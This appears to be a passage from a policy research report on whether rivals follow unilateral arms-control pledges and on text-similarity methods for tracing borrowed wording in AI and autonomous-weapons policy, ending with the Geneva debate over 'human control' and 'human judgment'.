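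Moscow had accepted a distinction between chemical and biological weapons that Western governments were already making. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), Nixon ordered his departments to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and refer to the two programmes separately. But Britain had proposed in July 1968 that biological weapons be dealt with first, and that proposal is a likely common source for both the American and the Soviet positions. Nixon's announcement made the British approach more credible, because a major power had now given up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty.

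The sacrifice was modest, since Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were slow, unreliable and hard to store, and the United States still had its nuclear and chemical weapons. His government also faced criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Soviet leaders had other reasons to cooperate. Both governments cared more about their talks on nuclear weapons and missile defence, and Soviet relations with China were getting worse.

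The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a vast scale. From 1973 it hid much of a new offensive programme inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

To show that its renunciation was real, the United States began destroying its stocks in front of the press in 1971 and invited the Soviet health minister to see a converted facility. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Russian institute that studied the United States, later told Western historians that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them. The American example may therefore have influenced Soviet diplomats even though Soviet weapons work increased.

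### China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964 and declared that day that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or in any circumstances. China gave up little by promising this, because it did not yet have an arsenal with which it could sensibly have started a nuclear war.

The Soviet Union, by then China's rival, made a similar no-first-use promise in June 1982, nearly 18 years after China did. It is hard to credit China with this. NATO was preparing to put new American missiles in Europe, large crowds were protesting against them, and four prominent former American officials had just argued in *Foreign Affairs* for a no-first-use policy. The Soviet promise was well timed to influence that debate, and it suited the Warsaw Pact, which had more tanks than NATO. Russia dropped the promise in November 1993,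 when its conventional forces were much weaker.

India, another of China's rivals, adopted no first use after its nuclear tests in May 1998. In 2003 it added an exception, reserving the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a biological or chemical attack. Pakistan, which has weaker conventional forces than India, has refused to make the promise. So have the United States, Britain and France. Gorbachev suggested in October 1991 that the nuclear powers jointly declare no first use, but they did not.

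A state's military position explains this record better than China's example does. Governments that feared losing a conventional war kept the option of using nuclear weapons first. China was still seeking commitments from others in July 2024, when it proposed that the nuclear powers promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the analyst Tong Zhao advises other governments to stop dismissing the proposal and ask Beijing how it would work, including how Beijing would distinguish using a weapon from detonating one as a demonstration.

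### Two recent refusals

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 18 April 2022 that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of "direct-ascent" anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth and smash a satellite into debris. The White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) described the pledge as the first by any country and stated the aim of making it an international norm. The document criticised Russia for a test in November 2021 and China for one in 2007, but did not mention that the United States had destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008.

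The Americans then took the idea to the United Nations. On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a resolution calling on states not to conduct such tests, according to the UN voting record for *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022). China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Of the four countries that had carried out such tests, only the United States voted in favour, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*.

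China, Russia and five other governments called the pledge "a step in the right direction, although insufficient" in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement on the initiative on undertaking political commitment* (2022). They objected that a state could make the pledge and still build anti-satellite missiles, test them without hitting anything and fire them in a war. They also said that states with the missiles would keep an advantage over those without them, and that nobody had agreed on definitions or a way to check compliance. The argument about unfair advantage is weak coming from China and Russia, which had the missiles too, but the pledge did leave every existing weapon in place.

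Russia and China preferred a treaty against weapons in space, along with a Russian promise not to be the first to put them there. On 1 November 2022 the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted on both sides' texts, as *First Committee 28th meeting* (2022) records. It approved the American text by 154 votes to 8, with China and Russia against, and the Russian text by 123 to 50, with the United States against. Each side wanted the other to join its commitment. The American pledge did not rule out operating weapons in orbit, and in September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it was doing so, as CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reported.

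The pledge did spread among other states, from a clear starting date and in recognisable wording, but the two rivals whose tests Harris had criticised did not join. By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, according to the Lieber Institute's *Russia’s Alleged Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapon*. Fifty-four companies from 17 countries signed a separate statement of support. In 2025 Italy proposed that states consider making the commitment legally binding.

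Russia has also gone first without its rivals following. In February 2019, the day after the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty that banned intermediate-range land-based missiles, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region before the United States did. The United States and its NATO allies believed that Russia had already broken the treaty with a missile called the 9M729, so they had little reason to trust the offer. Putin added a proposal for mutual inspections in October 2020. The Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich, writing in the same annex as Zhao, says the United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022. Russia ended it in August 2025. Stefanovich thinks the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe, though he acknowledges the argument that Russia lacked the industrial capacity to deploy the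 missiles.

### The cases compared

| First move | Rival's response and delay | Did the rival take over the wording? | What else could explain the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 16 Oct 1964: no first use of nuclear weapons | Soviet pledge after nearly 18 years, dropped in 1993; Indian pledge after about 34 years; United States never | The basic promise; India added an exception | Conventional strength; protests in Europe |
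| United States, 25 Nov 1969: no biological weapons | Soviet draft treaty after 16 months and signature after 29; secret programme continued | Identical treaty drafts in 1971, developed from a British proposal | Nuclear talks; tension with China |
| Soviet Union, 29 July 1985: halt to nuclear tests | Refused; American tests stopped after seven years | No | End of the Cold War; completed American build-up |
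| United States, 27 Sept 1991: withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons | Matching Soviet steps after eight days | Many of the same measures | Gorbachev's earlier proposals; lack of money |
| Russia, Feb 2019: no first deployment of intermediate-range missiles | Never matched | No | American belief that Russia was already cheating |
| United States, 18 Apr 2022: no destructive anti-satellite missile tests | China and Russia voted against it within eight months | No, though other states did | War in Ukraine; preference for a wider treaty |

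### What the successes share

Low military value seems to help. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers thought nearly useless, and the American navy already wanted to remove some of the nuclear missiles that Bush withdrew from ships. But low value isn't enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that blowing up satellites in tests brings little advantage, but China and Russia still would not promise to stop.

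Ease of verification doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures either. Other countries can track the debris from a destroyed satellite, while the 1991 withdrawals included no agreed inspections and a laboratory can easily hide biological weapons work. Verification matters more for whether a rival's commitment can be relied on. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly continued its weapons program.

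Bidgood and Revill suggest that whether a rival follows depends partly on how far each side has got in developing its weapons. In 1985 the United States was still building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union was finishing a smaller programme. By 1991 both had largely completed their programmes, so neither had to stop halfway. If this is right, a country that restrains its military AI first will find it hard to get rivals to follow, because armies are still developing the technology quickly and expect to gain from further work.

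Relations between the rivals also improved between 1985 and 1991. Reagan's officials barely knew Gorbachev when he announced his moratorium in 1985. By 1991, Bush had known him for six years, and their governments had just cooperated against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Yet warm relations may not be essential. India and Pakistan have both refrained from nuclear tests since 1998, through several crises, though no treaty between them requires it. The political scientist Rabia Akhtar cites them as an example of restraint that makes rivals more predictable without leading to negotiations.

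Bidgood and Revill recommend telling a rival privately before making an announcement. They note that Washington dismissed the 1985 moratorium partly because Gorbachev went public so soon after writing to Reagan. But Bush gave even less warning in 1991, when, according to Koch, Moscow learned of his plans only hours before the speech. Bush did telephone Gorbachev to explain them, and Gorbachev had more reason to believe him, so the amount of notice probably mattered less than the credibility of the person giving it.

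Rivals may also be more likely to follow when they already want roughly what the first adopter offers. This fits both the 1991 success and the recent failures. Gorbachev had been proposing nuclear cuts for years. China and Russia wanted a different agreement on space, and an American promise about one kind of test did not bring it closer. If so, going first works best when the rival is nearly persuaded, and the first adopter then deserves less credit for the result.

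### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

Well-known cases are a biased sample. Historians write about the Biological Weapons Convention and the withdrawals of 1991 because something came of them. A government that quietly cancelled a weapon and got no response may not appear in any history. Suppose, hypothetically, that states have restrained themselves first 100 times and rivals followed ten times. If historians recorded eight of the ten successes and nine of the 90 failures, the success rate among known cases would be 47 per cent (8 of 17), when the true rate is 10 per cent.

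The count also depends on what qualifies as a success. If success requires a matching step within a year, only 1991 counts. If a signature is enough, 1972 also counts, and a looser standard could include the end of American testing in 1992. Even if the six cases were a random sample and three were successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 12 to 88 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because the cases aren't independent. Washington and Moscow were on opposite sides in five of them, and Gorbachev was a central figure in two.

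## How can copied wording be told from wording reached independently?

Historians can credit President Bush's speech of September 1991 with much of the Soviet response because Gorbachev matched specific measures within eight days. AI commitments rarely provide such clear evidence of influence, because they consist mostly of words and many governments were already using similar ones. Researchers therefore have to ask whether a rival's text resembles the first adopter's more closely than chance and shared circumstances would explain. Software can measure how similar the texts are, but researchers need other evidence to explain the similarity.

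### Measures of likeness

The most literal method lists every sequence of two, five or ten consecutive words in each text and counts the sequences that appear in both. "Human control over weapons", for example, contains the two-word sequences "human control", "control over" and "over weapons". Short sequences detect light borrowing, but they also match common phrases such as "of the". Two authors seldom write the same ten words in a row by chance, but long sequences can miss copied text that has been lightly edited, because changing one word in the middle of a sentence can break ten of its ten-word sequences.

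Political scientists took these methods from other fields. *Data Innovation for International Development* (2017) describes a study that used an algorithm from gene sequencing to compare sections of American bills. Another study used plagiarism software to measure how much of an existing state law reappeared in a new proposal.

A raw count of shared sequences favours long documents, which have more chances to match. Jaccard overlap corrects for this by dividing the number of shared sequences by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts together:

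*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Here *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in the two texts, and *J* ranges from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (identical sets). The botanist Paul Jaccard published the measure in 1901, in a study of alpine plants.

Jaccard overlap works badly when one text is much longer than the other. If China copied a 30-word American pledge in full into a 3,000-word white paper, all 29 of the pledge's two-word sequences would reappear, but the overlap would be only about 0.01 because the white paper contains nearly 3,000 sequences. A better measure in such cases is the share of the shorter text's sequences that reappear in the longer one, which here is 100 per cent.

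Neither measure recognises a paraphrase. For that, researchers use sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a language model assigns to a sentence, and the model's training pushes sentences with similar meanings towards similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists, **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top line multiplies the corresponding entries and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical lists score 1, and sentences with unrelated meanings usually score much lower.

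An embedding model would probably find some similarity between "people must decide when to fire" and "no machine may launch a weapon by itself", which share no two-word sequence. But any two governments' statements about human control of weapons will tend to score high, whether or not either government has read the other's. Models can also place a sentence close to its negation, since "a treaty is necessary" and "a treaty is not necessary" have the same subject and nearly the same words.

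Researchers can also give rare phrases more weight than common ones. In a collection of *N* documents, a phrase that appears in *n* of them gets the weight

*w* = ln(*N* / *n*)

With 100 documents, a phrase found in two of them has a weight of ln(100/2) = 3.91, and a phrase found in 60 has a weight of 0.51, so one shared rare phrase counts nearly eight times as much as a common one. Researchers often multiply this weight by the number of times the phrase occurs in a text and call the result TF-IDF. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses TF-IDF and cosine similarity in a tool that scores how strongly AI proposals emphasise priorities such as national security. The tool is not designed to detect who copied whom.

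How rare a phrase is depends on the collection of documents used for comparison. "Human control" would be rare among 100 trade agreements but common among 100 statements on autonomous weapons, so a researcher who picks the wrong collection can make an ordinary phrase look distinctive.

### A worked example

After the Trump–Xi talks of September 2026, both governments announced a new dialogue on AI. The American account gave its purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". Each phrase has ten words and therefore nine two-word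 sequences. The phrases share eight of these and differ in the last, so there are ten distinct sequences in total and the overlap is 8/10, or 0.80.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In September 2026 Xi told Trump that AI must be kept under human control, according to a loose English paraphrase of his remarks. The 2024 phrase has twelve two-word sequences and the paraphrase has six, and they share only "human control". The overlap is 1 / (12 + 6 − 1) = 1/17, or about 0.06.

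A program that looked for high scores would report the first pair, even though its texts match because the two sides agreed on them together. It would discard the second pair, in which an important idea recurs after nearly two years. Neither score shows who influenced whom. Xi took part in both statements about human control, so in 2026 he may have been repeating himself.

The scores also depend on the researcher's choices. If "SI" and "AI" count as the same word, the overlap in the first pair rises from 0.80 to 1. Using five-word sequences instead lowers it from 0.80 to 0.71. Using ten-word sequences lowers it to zero, because each phrase then forms a single sequence and the last word differs.

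Translation matters even more. Three hours before publishing the list of outcomes, Xinhua put out another English account of the same release, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), which gave the purpose as "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits". This version's overlap with the American phrase is only 5/11, or 0.45. Its overlap with Xinhua's later version is the same, so by this measure the later version is closer to the White House's wording than to Xinhua's earlier one.

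Xi's remark on human control shows the same problem. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026) gives it in Chinese, and a literal translation would be "maintain human control over AI technology". That version shares three sequences with the 2024 nuclear phrase, for an overlap of 0.21. In *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi says that the technology "must develop under human control", and the overlap is only 0.06.

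| Texts compared | Shared two-word sequences | Distinct sequences | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American phrase and Xinhua's second version | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| American phrase and Xinhua's first version | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Xinhua's two versions | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| 2024 nuclear phrase and Xi's 2026 remark, loose paraphrase | 1 | 17 | 0.06 |
| 2024 nuclear phrase and Xi's 2026 remark, literal translation | 3 | 14 | 0.21 |

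(These counts treat "AI-related" as one word.)

### Why similar wording may not mean influence

Two documents may share wording because both drew on a common source. American state legislatures often work from "model" bills written by outside organisations. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes the usual way of tracing these bills, by finding the model bill, collecting legislation from many states and searching it for reused text. A researcher who left out the model bill might conclude that one state had copied another. A study of military AI commitments would need to include the law of war, the Geneva guiding principles of 2019 and earlier UN resolutions, since diplomats from every major power have read them.

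Governments may also have drafted the words together, in which case publication dates can mislead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Xi spoke on 24 September 2026 of exchanging "views on risks and benefits". The White House published its account a day later, so China went first judging by dates alone. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had worked with Chinese officials on the planned channel for AI incidents the weekend before. Negotiators may well have settled the phrase before either leader used it in public.

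When two governments publish versions of a jointly drafted text, the differences can be more informative than the similarities. China's list uses "AI" throughout, so Beijing did not adopt "super intelligence", at least in that document, even though Washington had announced that it would. Four days after the talks ended, Trump signed an executive order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with his own term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If American agencies comply, the wording of their documents will match everyone else's less closely, even where policy has not changed.

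Translation can create or hide a resemblance between Chinese and American documents. A translator who knows the American documents may use their established term for a Chinese expression with a different history, while another may use a new synonym for an expression that Chinese officials did borrow. Comparing the texts in Chinese removes some of these choices but adds the choice of how software should divide the text into words, since written Chinese has no spaces. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, gave their program a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms to keep compound expressions together.

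Diplomats rely on stock phrases too. "To exchange views" appears in accounts of meetings on almost any subject, so two governments can both use it without one having borrowed it from the other. Researchers who study American legislation have faced the same problem. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) describes a scale that an earlier team used to classify pairs of sections from health-care bills. The scale distinguishes sections that contain the same policy idea from those that only share a topic, and it has a separate category for "boilerplate". Weighting phrases by rarity automatically discounts some boilerplate, but it doesn't show whether a rare phrase expresses a policy.

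Finally, people who face similar problems often write similar rules. Many governments publish registers of the AI systems they use. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) points out that these registers may look alike because officials face the same administrative problems or have few ready-made categories for describing AI. Likewise, anyone writing a rule for autonomous weapons will probably need the words "operator", "target" and "test".

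All these explanations make a match more likely in the absence of influence, and so reduce what the match can prove. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | influence) / P(match | no influence)

Suppose that a researcher starts with a 20 per cent belief that China drew on an American text, which is odds of 0.25. A rare phrase would have a 30 per cent chance of appearing in the Chinese document if there had been influence and a 2 per cent chance otherwise. Finding it multiplies the odds by 15 and raises the researcher's belief to 79 per cent. The researcher then learns that officials on both sides had read an older UN paper containing the phrase, which raises its chance of appearing without American influence from 2 to 25 per cent. The match now multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the belief falls back to 23 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

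Low overlap does not rule influence out either, as the Soviet case of "non-provocative defence" suggests.

### Evidence that would support a causal claim

To show influence, a researcher would first need dated drafts. If a Chinese draft from before an American pledge lacks a phrase and a draft from soon afterwards contains it, the timing fits American influence. If the earlier draft already has the phrase, the pledge cannot be its source. The final document doesn't show when a phrase was added, because officials may work on a text for years before publishing it.

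*Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) introduces DocuToads, a program that measures the edits between two versions of a political text. Earlier algorithms treated a moved paragraph as a deletion followed by new writing, which greatly exaggerated the change. This matters for negotiating texts because a chair may reorder sections without altering what they require.

The researcher should also choose the phrases before searching the rival's documents. Among 1,000 candidate phrases that each have a 1 per cent chance of turning up by accident, about ten will match even if nobody has copied anything. A researcher who chooses phrases after searching can present those ten as evidence. Odd phrases are better candidates than common ones, and mistakes are better still. Scholars of medieval manuscripts use shared errors to work out how copies are related, because two scribes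 are unlikely to have made the same unusual error independently. A peculiar definition or a wrong date could similarly help show that two policy documents are related.

Comparing rivals with similar states that paid no attention to the first adopter's pledge would help to separate influence from a general trend. Suppose the share of documents using a phrase rises from 10 to 40 per cent among rivals after the pledge, and from 10 to 30 per cent among the comparison states. Influence could then explain only 10 of the 30 percentage points of the rivals' increase. Such comparison states are hard to find because a public pledge reaches every foreign ministry. There are also very few rivals, and a percentage based on China and Russia alone would mean little.

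The researcher could avoid this problem by comparing phrases instead of states, using a set from the American declaration and equally rare phrases on the same subject from academic papers that no government had promoted. If the American phrases then appeared in Chinese documents much more often than the academic ones, the general growth of interest in military AI would not explain the difference. A common source still might, so the researcher would have to exclude phrases in the declaration that have a known earlier origin.

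The most direct evidence would come from negotiators' records, which can show who proposed a phrase, what its author had been reading and who objected to it. To identify how an AI register's design spread, Das and Guha similarly want evidence of contact between the governments that adopted it, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, shared professional networks or the designers' own decisions. Declassified files provide some of this evidence for the arms-control cases of 1969 to 1991, but few comparable records on military AI are open. Interviews can fill some of the gap, though officials may exaggerate their own country's influence or deny having copied a rival.

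### What studies of AI policy texts have found

State guidance on AI in American schools provides clear evidence of copying. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, examined 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. They counted shared sequences of five, eight and ten words, and used the embedding model Sentence-BERT to find near-identical sentences. They found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 shared sentences with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. The phrase count can make copying look more extensive than it is because the phrases overlap. A copied passage of 300 words contains 291 ten-word phrases, so about 21 such passages would produce the whole total.

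Some of the copying had a common source. TeachAI, an initiative the nonprofit Code.org helped launch, published a template for school guidance. Wyoming used it word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Someone who compared only West Virginia's and Utah's guidance could easily have concluded, wrongly, that one state had copied the other. Memon and colleagues state that their counts of shared phrases imply no direction of influence.

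The study used citations to look for the direction of influence. Twenty-one of the 36 jurisdictions cited at least one other, 61 times in all, but only eight of these citations acknowledged taking something specific. Wisconsin, for example, described material as "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 only pointed readers to another state's work. Publishing early helped a state get noticed but did not guarantee it. Oregon published the first guidance in August 2023 and became one of the most cited states, while California published a month later and was cited by only four. Geography seems to have mattered little. On average, two states had about an eighth of their combined sources in common, and pairs within the same region were no more alike than other pairs.

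The study also shows how quickly a document's history is lost. Memon and colleagues could not follow a phrase from one draft to the next because they used only the latest version of each state's guidance, and 72 per cent of the documents had no version history. Yet the oldest guidance was only three years old, and all of it was public.

Outside schools, the evidence concerns features and goals more than exact wording. Das and Guha compared 17 AI registers and repositories, which cover 72 countries. They recorded which of 23 kinds of information each one asked for, such as a system's legal basis or the risks it posed, and calculated the Jaccard overlap for every pair. They then tested whether registers that governments created within two years of each other were more alike than those created further apart. To see how large a difference chance alone could produce, they repeatedly shuffled the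 registers' dates and recalculated it.

The 17 registers showed no significant convergence. This counts against the idea that governments were all copying the latest trend. But 17 registers yield at most 136 pairs, and pairs that include the same register are not independent, so the test could have missed a moderate amount of copying.

National AI strategies have converged much more. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded the goals, approaches and principles in 74 of them. Support for AI research appears in 71 and support for ethical AI use in 68, but the strategies still differ on human-rights goals, public participation, and diversity and inclusion. Under the rarity formula, the research goal has a weight of ln(74/71), or 0.04, and the ethical goal has a weight of 0.08. A government's promise to support AI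 research is therefore almost no evidence of whose strategy it has read. Faveri and Bhasin warn that analysts who ignore timing may attribute a similarity to communication or coercion when governments responded independently at the same time.

Even an identical word can mean different things. Guo and Zhang examined AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025, and looked at which words appear within 15 words of each other. They scored each pair of words by how much more often the two appear together than chance would predict:

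NPMI = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of 15-word windows that contain word *x*, *p*(*y*) is the share that contain word *y*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 when the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always occur together. If each word appears in 10 per cent of the windows and both appear in 5 per cent, the score is ln(0.05/0.01) / −ln(0.05), or 0.54.

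In the European texts, the word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.38, and in the Chinese texts it was "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three use a shared vocabulary to govern fundamentally different things. A shared promise of "AI safety" therefore may not mean agreement.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so some of the difference comes from the language. The collection also includes a European law, an American executive order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative, which would use different vocabulary even if one government had written all three. The European law often mentions health, safety and fundamental rights together, so a stock legal phrase may account for much of the link with "health".

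None of these studies measures whether one military rival adopts another's wording. Guo and Zhang come closest because they cover both the United States and China, but they pool three years of general AI policy and do not trace any phrase from one government to the other. Researchers could apply the same methods to military texts, but with less help from the governments involved. Wisconsin's officials openly credited Washington state, while a Chinese or Russian defence ministry would have good reason not to credit the Pentagon.

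## Whose words about human control of weapons spread?

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons provide some evidence that is usually missing for military texts. The chair has circulated dated drafts, and delegates often have to request changes in front of everyone else, although he also consults them privately. Two phrases about the role of humans have competed there since the informal meetings began in 2014. The Pentagon published one in 2012, and a small British campaign group proposed the other a few months later. The talks are therefore a good test of whether the first state to publish a policy also sets the vocabulary.

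### What the two phrases require

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. It requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive bans no class of weapon and sets no minimum level of judgment. American officials have explained that people can exercise this judgment when deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so nobody necessarily has to supervise the weapon after activation. The Pentagon kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it revised the directive in January 2023.

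The competing phrase grew out of a debate about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, assured the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. The next month Article 36, a group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, published a paper on what such control amounted to. The group called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, adding "meaningful" to words the government was already using.

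In 2016 the researcher Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 broke the idea of meaningful human control down further, into predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability. In its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), Article 36 asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that do not allow such control and to use others only with it.

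If a commander sent a drone to search a large area for tanks over several days, Pentagon reviewers might find enough human judgment in the choice of area and target and in the software testing. Article 36 would probably object that the commander knew too little about what might trigger an attack, or where and when it would happen.

The United States made a serious argument against "control" in a 2018 working paper. The paper described an operator who controls every part of a weapon but approves its recommendations by reflex, and so exercises hardly any judgment. This example shows that control is not enough, but it doesn't show that judgment would be, since a commander can carefully decide to launch a weapon and then be unable to stop it.

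### Early statements and the principles of 2019

At the first informal meeting in 2014, several governments took up the phrase "meaningful human control", while the United States kept its own. At the March 2019 session, most of the European governments that spoke about the human role used the word "control", judging by the statements that the Dutch peace organisation PAX collected in *Convergence* (Kayser and Beck, 2019). Twenty European states spoke at that session, at least 14 of them about the human role.

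Belgium called meaningful human control "an essential and central element" of the discussions. Austria also used the phrase, and said that weighing civilian harm against military advantage "requires a distinctively human judgement". Bulgaria wanted human control over a weapon's whole life cycle, with the degree depending on the context. Estonia used the campaigners' word "control", but its position was close to the United States'. It called human control a practical way of complying with the law, denied that any separate legal rule required it, and was not convinced that a new treaty was necessary.

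PAX compared the wording qualitatively because it wanted to inform delegates about the range. Kayser and Beck did not assign numerical codes or count how often each phrase appeared. They write that all European states agreed on a "red line" for autonomy, but they knew of no statement at the March session from Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia or Denmark, so the claim has to rest on something else for those countries. PAX was also campaigning for limits on these weapons, so it had a reason to stress agreement.

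The expert group could not agree on either side's phrase. In 2018 it listed ten possible guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2019 it added an eleventh, on "human-machine interaction", and the convention's members endorsed the full list that November. Under the new principle, this interaction may take various forms and should ensure compliance with the law, and its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

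The eleven principles contain neither "meaningful human control" nor "appropriate levels of human judgment". The word "control" appears only in "a responsible chain of human command and control", which is ordinary military language. But the principles' emphasis on context suited the United States, which had argued that no fixed level of human judgment was right for every weapon.

### The rolling text, draft by draft

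Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, used both "control" and "judgement" in his first rolling text, dated 26 July 2024. The text would have banned autonomous weapons that operate "without appropriate control or human judgement", and it required states to ensure both throughout a weapon's life cycle. The wording left unclear whether "human" applied to control as well as judgement.

That placement became the main dispute over the draft's opening statements on the human role when delegates met in August, according to the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024). Many delegations wanted "human" before "control" as well. Others replied that "control" without an adjective reflected what the group had already agreed. Replacing "human judgment" with "human control" also had substantial support, and would have removed the American term "judgment" from that part of the text.

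Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, reports that the United States, Russia, India, Israel and a few others wanted to keep the language from earlier reports. Pakistan answered that the group would not have needed a three-year mandate just to readopt its old conclusions. Varella works for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that supports a treaty, and in her accounts she openly criticises the states that oppose one.

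By November the chair had combined "control" and "judgement" in one phrase. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that a version dated 8 November would have prohibited the use of weapons operating without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The version of 26 November kept the phrase. In *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Article 36 welcomed the text's combination of a duty to ensure control and a ban on weapons without it.

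Delegates debated the phrase at length in March 2025. Varella (2025), in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, says a majority wanted to keep it or something similar, while others wanted to delete it. Supporters of the phrase understood it differently, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025). Sweden thought it captured the need for meaningful human control while leaving room for different circumstances. Australia accepted it as a "pragmatic compromise" but considered "meaningful human control" vague. Finland, which like Britain had preferred "human involvement", said it could accept "human control" only if "context-appropriate" came before it.

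France and Portugal thought that "control" was sufficient but were willing to add "judgment". South Korea called the phrase the core problem in that part of the draft. It agreed with the United States that the wording should be "control and human judgment", and offered "human judgment and control" as an alternative. Later that year, the chair issued a background paper with "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its title, as listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. South Korea had suggested that order, though this doesn't prove that the chair took it from South Korea.

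The legal status of the phrase caused a deeper disagreement. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the law of war already implicitly requires human control and judgment. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States considered human control and judgment useful for complying with the law but not legal requirements in themselves. Australia had proposed moving the phrase out of the part of the text about existing law.

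The chair moved the phrase in December 2025. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports his explanation that the old location was for existing obligations and the new one was for obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move addressed an American and Australian objection and left the phrase's wording unchanged.

Other changes in December were less favourable to the campaigners. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the expert group, known in UN documents as the GGE on LAWS, describes human judgment and control as necessary for complying with the law. It lists measures that states "should" take, such as keeping a responsible chain of command, limiting where and for how long a weapon operates, and making sure that someone can deactivate it in time. But Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous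 Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft no longer clearly banned weapons without such control. The chair said he had streamlined this part of the text to avoid duplication, which leaves open who wanted the ban removed.

In March 2026 the United States refused to accept "human control" and instead proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations considered this too weak to protect civilians, according to Varella's *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (2026). The American position had hardened since March 2025, when, by South Korea's account, the United States had supported "control and human judgment".

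UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two more drafts, dated 5 June and 7 July 2026, before the September session. Paragraph 36 of the July draft required "human judgement and control", so the American proposal had failed. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the detailed measures under that paragraph. It also noted a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which Human Rights Watch had missed in the December version.

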